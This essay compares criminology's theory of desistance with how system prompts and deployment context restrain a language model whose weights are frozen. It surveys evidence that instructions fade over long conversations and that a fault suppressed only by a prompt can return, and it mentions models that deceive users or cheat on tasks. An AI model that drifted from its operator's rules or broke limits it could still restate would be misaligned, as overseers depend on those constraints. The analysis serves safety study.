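# Can deployment context act as a social bond for an AI model whose weights are frozen?

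## Social bonds, turning points and deployed language models

Most people who repeatedly commit crimes eventually stop. Criminologists call stopping for good *desistance*. One leading theory is that ordinary ties, such as a marriage or a steady job, restrain a former offender by gradually giving him something to lose. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, can also behave badly, and its developers can correct it with further training. Companies then put the model to use amid instructions, users, records and checks that look a little like a job. The question is whether those surroundings can keep a corrected model behaving well, as a marriage or a job, on this theory, keeps a former offender from reoffending.

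### How criminologists describe stopping

In *Understanding Desistance from Crime*, Laub and Sampson (2001), the two American researchers behind the theory of ties, distinguish termination, the time at which a person's offending ends, from desistance, the causal process that supports termination and maintains it afterwards. They compare this to divorce, which happens on a particular date but is part of a separation that begins earlier and continues later. The date of termination is hard to establish because an offence can be identified as someone's last only after years without another, and they cite the criminologist David Farrington's warning that even five or ten years without an offence do not guarantee that offending has ended. They would also reserve the term "desistance" for people with a record of frequent and serious offending, which excludes a teenager who shoplifts once and never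 again, a case that needs no theory to explain it.

A newer definition puts the change inside the person. *But What Does It Mean?* (Rocque, 2021), a paper for the US National Institute of Justice, defines desistance as a decline, generally after adolescence, in "criminality", meaning an individual's risk of antisocial conduct. Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi hold instead that people commit fewer crimes as they age while their underlying propensity stays about the same. Laub and Sampson leave the point open, though they suggest that a trait like self-control can change with the quality of a person's ties. The disagreement also matters for machines, because good conduct can come from a changed disposition or a changed situation. The two are very hard to tell apart in a human life, but they have separate locations in a language model, so an engineer can change one without changing the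 other.

A *turning point* is a life event, such as a marriage or a steady job, that redirects a criminal career. *A Life-Course View of the Development of Crime* (Sampson and Laub, 2005) describes it as a deflection in a long-term pathway that began earlier, so the many marriages that leave the pathway unchanged are not turning points. On Sampson and Laub's account, the change comes from a *social bond*, a tie to people or institutions that restrains a person from breaking rules. Hirschi's classic version of the idea has four elements: attachment, commitment, involvement and belief. *Informal social control* is restraint that comes from family, work and community rather than from police and courts.

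The idea of having something to lose is older. In *Social Disorganization and Stake in Conformity*, Toby (1957) argued that one boy in a slum becomes a thief while another from similar circumstances does not because they differ in their *stake in conformity*. This stake is what a person would lose by being caught breaking the rules. Weak control by parents and neighbours could not explain the difference, since both boys grew up with it, and he took temptation to be universal. A boy who does well at school and turns to burglary risks the approval he now enjoys and the career he has reason to expect, while a boy whom everybody already disapproves of has little left to lose. The loss need not be material, because disgrace is a powerful sanction for anyone with social honour. A boy also needs a larger stake to resist stealing where the other boys steal. To have such a stake, a person must have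 some standing now, expect to keep it and mind losing it.

Sampson and Laub's *age-graded theory of informal social control* combines these ideas. Crime becomes more likely when a person's bond to society weakens, and the institutions that supply the bond change with age, from parents who supervise and care in childhood, to school and friends in adolescence, to marriage, work and sometimes military service in adulthood. The theory's boldest claim is that strong adult ties can gradually redirect a criminal career, even after a delinquent childhood. Laub and Sampson liken the process to investment. Years of shared life or steady work accumulate, often without any decision to reform, until a man finds he has invested too much in his marriage or job to risk losing it. The process can also work in reverse, since a prison term makes a man harder to employ, which weakens a bond that might have stopped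 his next offence.

They built the theory on the lives of 500 delinquent boys and 500 others, whom Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck of Harvard Law School began to study in 1940. Critics reply that the men who marry may be the ones who were already ready to settle down. Other researchers put identity first. Brookings' *A better path forward for criminal justice* describes their view that a job or a wife does little for a man until he sees himself differently.

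### What happens when a model answers

A language model is a network of small calculating units arranged in layers. Its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next, and they strongly influence what the model produces from a given input. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how developers set them. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Post-training then refines the model, either with chosen examples of the desired behaviour or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. At this stage, developers can correct a model that, for example, deceives users or cheats on its tasks. Such faults are called *misalignment*, which Bengio and colleagues define as a propensity to use capabilities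 in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Like Rocque's "criminality", misalignment is a tendency rather than a single act.

*Deployment* means putting the finished system into use. From then on its weights are ordinarily *frozen*, meaning that use does not change them, largely because continual updates take so much data and computing power. *Memento-Skills* (Memento-Team, 2026), a paper on AI agents that improve by rewriting their own stored notes and programs, gives this as the reason most agents run on fixed weights. Such an agent can draw only on what training left in the weights and on the text it receives at the time. Developers do update models after release, often using feedback from users, but each update is another round of training that somebody decides to run.

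A model's *context* is the text it receives when it produces an answer. It consists of instructions, the conversation so far, results from tools such as a web search, and any notes the software has looked up. The *system prompt* is the part of the context that the operator (the company or person deploying the model) writes in advance and places before whatever a user types. An operator who supplies the same system prompt on every request provides *standing context*. The *deployed system* is the model together with its prompts, memory, tools and permissions. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

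Suppose a wholesale firm uses a model to handle supplier invoices. The system prompt states that any payment above €5,000 needs a named manager's consent and that an auditor reads the log every Friday. An employee types a request to pay €8,200 today because the manager is travelling. The firm's software joins the system prompt and the request into one text and submits it to the model; this is one *call*. The software splits the text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. Those numbers pass through the model's layers, where the weights multiply and combine them to produce a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The answer is that the payment has to wait, and it includes a draft message asking the manager for consent. The calculation uses the weights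 at every step but does not change them.

The software draws an answer $y$ from a probability distribution $p_\theta(y \mid c)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c$ for the context. With $\theta$ fixed, only a change in $c$ can change the distribution. If the firm submits the same text a year later, after forty thousand invoices and fifty Friday audits, the probabilities are the same as on the first morning. If it submits the request without the system prompt, the model has no record of the €5,000 limit. A chat program seems to remember earlier messages only because the software supplies them again with each new one. A human clerk doing the same work would have changed over that year, acquiring habits, a reputation with the auditor and perhaps the prospect of a promotion.

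### The question, and why it matters

In Sampson and Laub's theory, a spouse or an employer keeps a former offender from returning to crime. Can deployment context likewise keep a model from returning to its earlier behaviour after developers have corrected it by training and frozen its weights? This question is about the period after a successful correction, which corresponds to the period after a person's last offence, when he must continue to desist. Sampson and Laub wrote about men, so each inference from those men to software needs its own support.

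Deployment context could act as a social bond in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the context improves the model's behaviour while it is present, much as the line about the auditor might make careful answers more likely on every call that includes it. In the stronger sense, it builds up a restraint that strengthens over the years because there is more and more to lose, as the theory claims a good marriage does. This would also require something that accumulates and a party to whom the loss would matter.

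One way to probe the difference is to remove the context that changed the behaviour and see how much of the change remains. The test is imperfect, since a human bond such as marriage may also stop influencing behaviour once it ends.

The answer matters to the people who run these systems. A firm that builds on another company's model usually has little say in how that company trains it, but the firm writes the prompt, grants the permissions and reads the log. If deployment context can sustain good behaviour, such firms have real influence over how the model behaves, and designing the deployment is itself a safety measure. Otherwise, good behaviour has to come from training or from outside controls such as filters, narrow permissions and people who can halt the system.

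The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy developers already use, which combines safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when any one of them fails. A safeguard that acts only through context is lost when someone runs the model without that context. This problem is worst for open-weight models, which anybody can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that these models' safeguards are easier to remove and that people can use the models where nobody is monitoring. Relying on context also makes testing harder, because a trial under the wholesale firm's prompt measures the model and the prompt together, and a good result may not carry over to the next firm.

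Three changes to a frozen model that starts every call afresh might alter the answer. *Persistent memory* is stored text or records that a system writes in one session and reads in later ones. It adds information from past sessions to the context while the weights stay the same. *Continual learning* repeatedly updates a model's weights from experience gathered after its release, so a year of audited invoices could change the model itself. An *agentic role* is a lasting position in which an AI acts on its own for someone, with duties, permissions and a track record. Such a role might give the AI a standing that misconduct would put at risk.

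## How a human bond restrains, and whether the effect lasts

Comparing a deployed model with a former offender assumes that a good marriage or a steady job changes a man's conduct slowly and that the change lasts. Both assumptions need checking. A marriage brings several influences at once, and they work at different speeds. If most of its effect depends on his wife living with him at the time, the marriage is more like a line in a system prompt than the theory of social bonds suggests.

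### What a marriage or a job changes

Sampson and Laub asked men from the Boston sample, by then in old age, to describe the turning points in their lives. The men named marriage, military service, reform school, work and moving to another place. To varying degrees, these changes involve the same four processes. The new situation separates the man's present from his past, which Sampson and Laub call "knifing off" the past. It provides supervision together with support and room to grow. It also gives his days a structure and gives him a chance to see himself as a different sort of person. Bucklen's *Desistance-Focused Criminal Justice Practice* uses marriage to illustrate all four. A man who marries starts a new family, takes on obligations that come with support, develops new daily routines and often goes from being a "bachelor" to a "family man".

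Toby's stake, which is having something to lose, is separate from the four processes, although they interact with it. A wife who asks where her husband was last night restrains him only if he minds what she might do about the answer. Fixed hours restrain him even if he has little to lose, because he cannot break into a shop across town while he is working a night shift.

Sampson and Laub argue that marriage, work and the military reorder a man's short-term inducements to crime and, over time, redirect his long-term commitments. This suggests a rough ordering by how quickly the effects develop. Distance from old companions, supervision and routine can all begin in the first week. Laub and Sampson cite a study in which Londoners who left the city had a lower risk of reoffending than similar men who stayed. Support takes longer because it needs some trust on both sides. A new idea of oneself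 also takes longer. The stake takes longest if it comes from investment, since the man puts in more each year.

The men's own stories include restraints that work quickly and others that develop slowly. In Harvard Magazine's *Twigs Bent, Trees Go Straight*, Sampson describes wives who stepped in when their husbands went on drinking binges and steered them towards other company. One wife explained, "It's not how many beers you have, it's who you're drinking them with." Changing a man's drinking companions can restrain him on the first evening, but the effect can end just as quickly. Another man recalled an employer who trusted him with the money. That kind of trust usually takes months of good conduct to earn, though an employee can lose it in an afternoon.

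The criminologist Mark Warr thought that marriage might reduce offending mostly by changing whom people spend time with. Using a national survey of young Americans, he found that marriage sharply reduced the time people spent with friends and their exposure to delinquent ones, and that this shift appeared to account for the fall in offending. According to Laub and Sampson, he concluded that the result supports learning theories of crime, in which people pick up offending from those around them. If Warr is right, a marriage could restrain a man before he had invested much in it.

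### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers make the difference between a growing stake and an immediate influence easier to see. Suppose that a man commits an offence whenever the gain, $G$, exceeds the chance of getting caught, $p$, multiplied by his stake, $S$:

$$G > p \times S$$

Suppose the gain from offending is 20, in whatever units he cares about, and the chance of getting caught is one half. His stake in the marriage starts at zero and grows by 10 each year. After one year the expected loss is half of 10, or 5, so he still gains more than he expects to lose. The same is true after two years and after three, when the expected loss is 15. After four years the stake is 40 and the expected loss is 20, so the gain no longer exceeds the loss and he stops.

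Supervision changes $p$, the chance of getting caught, and can do so overnight. If his wife's attention raises $p$ from one half to four fifths, a stake of 25 is enough to stop him, and his stake passes 25 during the third year. On the wedding day, however, his stake is zero, so his expected loss from getting caught is also zero. In this example, supervision reduces the time before his stake is large enough to stop him, but it cannot replace the stake.

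The man in the example stops offending abruptly, whereas real offenders usually slow down first. Suppose instead that he meets four kinds of temptation, worth 5, 10, 15 and 20. His smoothly growing stake then outweighs them one at a time, the smallest in the first year and the largest in the fourth, so his offending declines gradually.

Now let the marriage break up after six years, when the stake is 60. What happens next depends on what he keeps.

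| After six years | Gain | Stake | Expected loss | Does offending pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The marriage continues | 20 | 60 | 30 | No |
| It ends and he keeps nothing | 20 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| It ends, but he keeps a job and a good name worth 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | No |
| It ends and he keeps a stake of 20, but crime now attracts him less | 8 | 20 | 10 | No |

If he keeps nothing, six years of good conduct give him no protection as soon as the marriage ends, and a new marriage would need another four years to restore the restraint. In the last two rows, he keeps a *residue*, the part of a change in behaviour that remains after the circumstances that caused it have gone. A residue can consist of things he could still lose or of a change in what he wants.

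The formula assumes that the man weighs gains and losses, and Sampson and Laub object to this assumption. They distinguish human agency, meaning purposeful choice, from the rational choice of economic models, arguing that people partly discover and construct their preferences by acting. A husband may come to dislike his old life because he has been living another one. The formula would show this as a fall in $G$ but would not explain it, so the example illustrates only the stake.

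### Evidence that the effect builds slowly

The case for gradual change depends heavily on the Glueck study. The Gluecks matched delinquents aged 10 to 17 with non-delinquent boys by age, ethnicity, IQ and the poverty of their Boston neighbourhoods, and collected information on them at about ages 14, 25 and 32. Sampson and Laub later searched criminal and death records up to age 70 and interviewed 52 of the delinquents. They chose men who had stopped offending, men who had continued and men who had gone back and forth.

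In *Trajectories of Change in Criminal Offending*, Laub, Nagin and Sampson (1998) used this material to test the comparison with investment. They studied only the delinquents, because their subject was how offenders stop. They reasoned that if investment in a relationship accumulates, the decline in offending should too, and the men who married early and then grew strongly attached should stop soonest. Year-by-year data supported this. The effect of a good marriage took time to appear and grew slowly until it inhibited crime. The childhood traits and family circumstances that predict who becomes an offender predicted, at best weakly, which offenders would stop.

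The finding applies only to marriages that became close. It also fits what psychologists have found in relationships unrelated to crime. In *A Longitudinal Test of the Investment Model*, Rusbult (1983) followed dating couples and found that commitment grew as people became more satisfied, invested more and had less attractive alternatives.

Several bonds can also act together. In *Assessing an Age-Graded Theory of Informal Social Control*, Doherty (2005) returned to the Glueck men and combined a cohesive marriage, stable employment and an honourable discharge from the military into one measure of how far each man was integrated into society. Men with more of these bonds offended less later, even after she allowed for their criminal propensity and earlier adult crimes. She found no sign that the bonds worked better for men with more self-control. This matters because the theory would explain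 reform poorly if bonds restrained only people who already had self-control.

Other results are harder to fit to slow accumulation. Sampson and Laub report that, in a later analysis of the same men, being married lowered the probability of crime by an estimated average of 35 per cent. The estimate came from the 52 interviewed men, followed from age 17 to 70, and held up among nearly 500 men followed to age 32. Because it is an average over married years, it is consistent with either an effect that starts small and grows or one that begins at the wedding and stays the same size.

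Age is also a confounder, because a man ten years into his marriage is ten years older. Sampson and Laub found that crime eventually declined in every group they followed, including the boys who, according to theories of lifelong criminality, were most likely to continue. When they held age constant, the same man was still less likely to commit crimes while married than while unmarried. This is evidence that marriage reduces crime, but it does not show how quickly the effect develops.

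Fatherhood is a clear case of a bond that changes behaviour quickly. Massenkoff and Rose (2024), in *Family Formation and Crime*, linked arrest records in Washington State to about a million births. Men's arrests for property crime, drugs and drunk driving fell by around 20 per cent, and most of the fall came six or seven months before the birth, when many of the men would just have learned of the pregnancy. They had invested almost nothing in the child by then, but the future they could expect had changed, and a man can have a stake in his future as well as in what he has already invested. The same fathers' arrests for domestic violence rose steeply at the birth, which offset about half of the improvement.

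Massenkoff and Rose found that arrests did not keep declining after the wedding, which counts against the idea that marriage restrains people more over time. However, their data cover parents in general, most of whom have no long criminal record, so the average could hide a slow effect among serious offenders. Arrests had already fallen by half over the three years before the wedding, which supports the critics' suspicion that people who marry were already giving up crime. The same may be true of people who find and keep jobs. Researchers can adjust statistically for differences they have measured, but not for a private decision to settle down.

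### When the bond ends

If marriage changes a man permanently, his conduct should not depend much on whether he is currently living with his wife. Horney, Osgood and Marshall (1996), in *Adult Patterns of Criminal Behavior*, examined this month by month. They interviewed 658 men, with an average age of 28, who had just entered the Nebraska prison system. Each man filled in a calendar of the two years before his arrest, marking the months in which he had worked, attended school, lived with a wife or girlfriend, drunk heavily or used drugs. On a second calendar, he marked the months in which he had committed burglary, robbery, assault, theft, fraud or other listed crimes. The study compared each man's months with his own other months, so stable differences in character between men cannot explain the results.

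The men's offending rose and fell with their circumstances, though many criminologists would have regarded them as set in their ways. Laub and Sampson quote the full account, *Criminal Careers in the Short-Term* (1995), as finding that moving in with a wife, compared with moving away from her, doubled the odds that a man would stop offending, and that moving away doubled the odds that he would start. Attending school cut the likelihood of any crime by 52 per cent. In months when the men used illegal drugs, their odds of committing some crime were six times as high.

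Living with a wife reduced crime, but living with a girlfriend increased crime overall and drug crime in particular. Having someone at home who notices when a man comes in therefore cannot fully explain the effect of living with a wife. A wife may bring attachment and something to lose that a girlfriend often does not, or the girlfriends may have belonged to the circles in which the men bought and sold drugs. Horney and colleagues favour the attachment explanation and connect the result with other research in which men with weak marital ties committed more crime.

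Work made surprisingly little difference to offending. Horney and colleagues suggest that their measure was too crude, because it recorded whether a man had a job that month and not whether he cared about keeping it. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and other evidence on work is also mixed. Laub and Sampson describe an American experiment that offered jobs to people from poor areas of nine cities. Overall, those who received jobs committed no less crime than a control group. But even minimum-wage work made those aged 27 or older more likely to stop offending, perhaps because a job restrains only people who are ready to value it.

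Losing work also seems to matter. Laub and Sampson cite evidence that spells of unemployment raise crime, and among the Glueck men, Sampson and Laub found that unstable employment was associated with more crime whether or not a man drank heavily. Both results fit a bond that restrains while it exists. But a man who loses his job also loses his wage, which leaves him with less to lose and more reason to steal, and neither result separates this effect from that of losing the bond.

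The Nebraska study cannot settle whether the effect of a long marriage persists after the marriage ends. Every man in it was offending seriously enough to end up in prison, and the calendars covered only two years, so the study could not have included a man who had stopped offending ten years earlier and stayed out of trouble after a divorce. It establishes that short-term circumstances strongly affect active offenders, but finding out whether the effect persists requires studying people whose marriages lasted.

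David Farrington and Donald West compared the same working-class London men before and after separation. Offending was 44 per cent higher during periods of separation than during periods of marriage, according to Pacific Standard's *Marriage May Calm a Criminal Impulse in Men*. This is what we would expect if the bond restrains a man only while it lasts, although some other problem in his life may cause both the offending and the separation.

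*When the Ties That Bind Unwind* (Bersani and Doherty, 2013) used divorce to test whether the restraining effect of marriage lasts. Criminologists had offered several explanations for the effect, including a new identity, stronger attachment, fewer opportunities and different routines. These are hard to measure, but each implies either an enduring change in the man or a situational one that depends on his being married. The results gave more support to a situational change, with important caveats, because divorce did harm, particularly after longer marriages. Loomas and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2025 and obtained a statistically significant coefficient in the same direction.

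If years of marriage mainly built up good habits, the men with the longest marriages should have coped best with divorce. The stake account predicts that they would cope worst. In the worked illustration, a divorce after two years makes no difference, because a stake of 20 had not yet stopped the man from offending, but a divorce after eight years removes a restraint that had worked for four years. Another explanation for the finding about longer marriages is that the end of a long marriage is more upsetting, and anger or despair can lead to crime without any change in what a man has to lose.

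New Zealand's records suggest that the upset of separation, rather than the loss of marriage's restraint, explains why divorcing men get into trouble, at least for men in general. Dasgupta, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Social and Health Outcomes around Divorce*, matched divorcing couples with similar couples who stayed married and had followed the same path before the separation. Men's police incidents nearly doubled at separation, from an annual rate of 2.5 per cent, and then returned to their earlier level. About a third of the rise came from domestic disputes. Dasgupta and colleagues attribute the spike to acute conflict rather than longer-term stress. If marriage had been the main restraint on these men, the increase should have lasted at least until they found new partners.

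Few of these men can have been serious offenders, though, and a man with no criminal past may have many other reasons to obey the law. Their employment also fell after separation, by 5 percentage points from 65 per cent, so some lost a job as well as a wife. Losing both could leave a former offender who had no other ties with nothing to restrain him.

Some human bonds, then, depend partly on present circumstances, and the theory's founders have moved towards that view. By 2005, Sampson and Laub had stopped treating marriage as a single turning point and instead described it as a state that men enter, leave and often enter again, with its influence changing as they do. A wife's watch over her husband's drinking, for example, depends on whether the two are still together. Sampson and Laub called the effect "nondevelopmental", meaning that they expected it to operate whatever the man's earlier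 history.

Some husbands lapse after their marriages end, so a lapse after the prompt is removed would not distinguish a language model from them. It would be better to compare whether the restraint grew stronger while the marriage or prompt was in place, and whether any of it became part of the husband or the model.

### What may remain

Defenders of lasting change can reply that people who leave a marriage or a job do not go back to where they started. They may have learned a trade, stopped drinking during the day and come to see themselves as reliable. Qualifications also remain after schooling ends, but education and training are not always associated with less crime. In a study of 106 offenders from Philadelphia, summarised by Laub and Sampson, completing high school and receiving vocational training in the military were both associated with less crime, but vocational training elsewhere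 and going to college were not.

The more ambitious claim is that offenders reform by changing how they see themselves. The criminologist Shadd Maruna collected life stories from 55 men and ten women and found that those who had reformed felt more in control of their future, took responsibility for it and found fulfilment in helping others. According to Laub and Sampson, he thinks that nothing inherent in a situation makes it a turning point and that people are the agents of their own change. A man who has changed in this way might lose his wife and still not return to crime. But Maruna's subjects were looking back, and someone who has stayed out of prison for years has good reason to tell his life as a story of inner reform, whatever kept him out.

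Sampson and Laub accept part of this. They now hold that desistance from crime is more than the presence of a bond, since many of the men they studied came to see themselves as family men, hard workers and good providers. Bucklen describes the remaining disagreement as being about which change comes first. In social control theories, the outward change comes first, and an inward change may or may not follow. A husband who never changes inwardly behaves well while the marriage lasts, and nobody, perhaps including him, can tell that he hasn't changed until it ends.

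Long periods of good conduct predict more of the same. The psychiatrist George Vaillant found that 45 per cent of alcohol-dependent people relapsed after two years without drinking, but only 9 per cent after five, according to Laub and Sampson. For crime, Bucklen cites research in which former offenders needed five to seven years without offending before their risk of arrest fell to a benchmark such as that of the general public. These figures are not necessarily evidence that restraint becomes part of a person's character.

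Falling relapse rates have another explanation. Suppose that of 100 people who stop drinking, 50 are certain to relapse within four years and 50 will never drink again. After five years only the second 50 are still sober, and the relapse rate has fallen to zero although nobody has changed. Real groups don't divide so neatly, but the people most prone to relapse still tend to do so early, which leaves a sober group less likely to relapse. The figures also don't separate people who kept their marriages and jobs from people who lost them, and that comparison is needed to show that a bond's effect outlasts the bond.

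The fathers in Washington State provide the best sign in these studies of an effect that outlasts the household in which it began. Their arrests stayed lower for several years, and unmarried parents accounted for virtually all of the long-term decline. Massenkoff and Rose point out that only 18 per cent of such couples still live together five years after the birth. They infer that the men's preferences changed, perhaps towards giving the future more weight. In support, they note that the decline lasted after a first child but was only temporary after a second. However, a father who hopes to see his child after the parents separate still has something to lose, so the bond may still be restraining him.

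Some of what remains after a bond ends may lie outside the person. Sampson and Laub point out in *A Life-Course Theory of Cumulative Disadvantage and the Stability of Delinquency* that a criminal record can keep a man out of work without changing how he sees himself, because it changes how others treat him. Outside effects should also be able to help him. After six years of steady work, he has references, savings and people who will vouch for him, even once the job has ended. If his old attitudes return, he might still hesitate to throw away these advantages.

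## What a context changes in a model with frozen weights, and what remains afterwards

Once a context is removed, a model with frozen weights retains none of its effect, because the weights do not change. By contrast, nobody can say in advance how much of a marriage's restraint will stay with a man after it ends. A context's effect while it is present is harder to predict. It can weaken during a single conversation, and the same sentence can transform one model's behaviour and leave another's unchanged.

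### Why the residue is zero

The earlier formula, $p_\theta(y \mid c)$, counted everything the model receives as context. To see what one part of that text does, it helps to separate the request, $x$, from the text around it, $c$, and to write the probability of an answer $y$ as

$$p_\theta(y \mid x, c)$$

At the wholesale firm, $x$ is the request to pay €8,200 today and $c$ is the system prompt with the payment limit and the Friday audit. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar separation to study models that play a character, with the same model without the character as the baseline. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the model's output is the whole set of probabilities, and that picking one answer from it is a separate step. Two different answers to the same request are therefore not evidence that anything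 in the model has changed.

Let $B_\theta(c)$ be the probability that the answer breaks the rule, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the rule-breaking answers. The effect of the context while it is present is $B_\theta(c) - B_\theta(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means that the software supplies the request alone. Now suppose that engineers measure the rate without the context, run the model with the context for a year, take the context away and measure again. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights at the start and $\theta_1$ for the weights at the end, the residue is

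$$R = B_{\theta_1}(\varnothing) - B_{\theta_0}(\varnothing)$$

When the weights are frozen, $\theta_1 = \theta_0$. Both terms are then the same calculation on the same inputs, so $R = 0$. The formula does not include the length of the deployment, so $R$ is 0 after a year under the prompt as well as after a single call.

Suppose the model pays without consent in 30 per cent of such cases when it has no system prompt and in 2 per cent when it has one. After the firm deletes the prompt, the probability returns to 30 per cent. The software draws each answer at random, so the number of these payments in the next 100 such requests would vary, but about 95 per cent of the time it would fall between 21 and 39. A count below 21 would be a reason to check whether some of the old context was still reaching the model.

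Old text can reach a model with frozen weights in several ways. The software may keep earlier turns of the conversation, the agent may open a file it changed last week, or the system may have saved notes. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), such notes altered agents' behaviour in later sessions. The model's later behaviour can also change if a developer trains the context's effect into the weights, or if the company that hosts the model replaces it with a new version.

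After his divorce, the man in the worked illustration might still find crime less attractive, or he might still have a job and a good name to lose. A model with frozen weights cannot keep a change like the first. Something like a good name could survive in records outside the model, but it would affect an answer only when the software put those records into the context.

### How text changes an answer without changing the weights

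Suppose an employee gives the model three lines from the firm's books: "Müller, €1,200: routine", "Okafor, €7,900: needs consent" and "Silva, €5,300: needs consent". A fourth line reads only "Brandt, €6,100:". A capable model will probably complete it with "needs consent", although nobody trained it on this firm's rule. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, which means that the model's answers start to follow a pattern or an instruction in the context while its weights stay the same.

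*Attention* makes this possible. At every layer, it compares the current token's list of numbers with those of earlier tokens and gives each earlier token a share, with the shares adding up to one. It then mixes information from those tokens into the current list in proportion to their shares. At the end of the Brandt line, large shares can go to the earlier amounts and their labels. Later layers process the mixture, and the final layer turns it into probabilities, with "needs" more likely than "routine". The weights determine how attention compares and mixes. The software discards the lists when it no longer needs them.

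An instruction works by the same route as the three examples, and researchers can measure how much it contributes. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) takes one fixed answer and compares its probability when a stretch of the context is intact with its probability when that stretch is altered. Because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the logarithms add up token by token:

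$$\Phi(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \log p_\theta(y_t \mid P_t) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \widetilde{P}_t) \right]$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, $P_t$ is everything before it with the intact context, and $\widetilde{P}_t$ is the same text with the context altered. Suppose an answer has two tokens. With the payment limit in place, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, so the answer has probability 0.72. With the limit altered, they are 0.2 and 0.6, which gives 0.12. The instruction makes this answer six times as likely, and $\Phi$ is the natural logarithm of six, about 1.8. If the two contexts were identical, $\Phi$ would be zero.

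### Two ways for an effect to vanish, and how it returns

When an engineer says the effect of a prompt "vanishes", they may mean that nothing carries over from one call to the next. This is the zero residue derived above, and it holds exactly for any frozen model.

The engineer may instead mean that the prompt loses influence during one long conversation, although its text is still there. The formula does not predict whether this happens or how much, because each new turn adds text and so changes $c$, and only measurement can show how a given model responds to the longer text.

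An effect that has vanished in either of these ways returns in full as soon as the operator supplies the same standing context with a new request. The model has no lapse to recover from, unlike a clerk who has let a rule slip for months and might need several reminders before he keeps to it again.

Standing context therefore restrains the model equally strongly on each new call, for as long as someone supplies it. By contrast, the restraining effect of a good marriage grew over the years in the Glueck data.

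### Fading within a long conversation

Models can drift away from their instructions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) traces this finding to a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, in which copies of LLaMA-2-70B, an older open-weight model, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to each other.

Newer models follow instructions for longer, but many still lapse as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in simulated conversations of 50 turns, using instructions that real users had given to chat programs, such as a ban on pronouns. When the user gave one instruction at the start, the share of replies that followed it fell by 26 per cent on average between the first turn and the last. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the share fell by no more than 12 per cent. The decline was steepest when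 instructions arrived one after another. Once three had accumulated, the share of replies that satisfied all of them had fallen by 63 per cent on average by the end.

Other tests show hardly any fading. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a rule and continued the conversation with related requests that never repeated it. The models fulfilled the request and followed the rule 91 per cent of the time at turn 3 and 90 per cent at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures. The shorter conversations and the choice of models may each explain part of the difference from Canaverde and colleagues' results.

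To check what had gone wrong in each of the 79 failures, Zhu and Yuan also copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the rule. It could do so in 70 of them. In those cases, the rule was still available to the model but no longer determined its answer. An auditor who asks a model for its payment limit may therefore get the right answer shortly before the model makes a payment that exceeds the limit.

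Assigned roles seem to fade more than simple rules do. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and AI judges scored the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54 after every fourth turn. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by the end of the conversation.

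#### What comes back when an instruction fades

Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned seven models eight fictional characters, among them the computer HAL 9000, and kept each conversation going for more than 100 rounds, comfortably within the length of text the models could handle. As the characters faded, the replies became more like those of the same model with no character assigned. The number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41 per cent. The characters faded faster when users asked for practical help than when they asked the character about itself.

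This return to baseline also affected safety. At first, the models in character answered more harmful requests than the baseline did. Later they refused more of them, because their trained caution came back as the role faded. A fading instruction thus exposes the behaviour that training left in the weights. If training corrected a fault, the corrected behaviour should reappear, but a fault that only the system prompt suppressed should return, and it may do so late in a conversation, which few tests cover.

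Long contexts can also move a model away from its trained behaviour. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied real programming sessions, one of them 9,643 steps long. At several points they asked a question in a copy of the session, so that the question could not affect what followed in the original. They compared the answers with those the model gave after meaningless filler of the same length. In 17 of 23 models, the session shifted the answers away from the usual manner of an AI assistant by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. For example, a model asked for its favourite programming language might name one instead of saying that it has no preferences.

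The shift was already present at the earliest points measured and did not grow over the session. It differed widely between recent models. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. These figures call for some caution because AI judges from different companies disagreed about the shift's average size and even its direction. The topic also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a model's internal calculations and found only slight drift in coding and writing, but much more in conversations about users' emotional troubles or whether AI systems are self-aware.

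#### Why influence weakens

Part of the explanation is that attention shares add up to one, so a fixed total is divided between the prompt and every new token. If attention were spread evenly, a 100-token prompt would receive half of it after another 100 tokens, a tenth after 900 and a hundredth after 9,900. Trained models do not spread attention evenly, so this calculation is only a starting point.

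Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, proved that something similar holds for a broad class of language models. The proof compares two prompts followed by exactly the same text, and bounds the difference they make to the model's internal state. With a prompt of $P$ tokens, $L$ layers and $t$ tokens of later text, the difference is at most a constant times

$$\frac{P(\log t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

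Because $t$ eventually grows faster than any power of its logarithm, the difference shrinks towards zero. The constant is too large for the bound to be useful for texts of ordinary length, so Xiang also measured the decline directly in small trained models. When the later text became ten times as long, between a fifth and just over a quarter of the difference remained.

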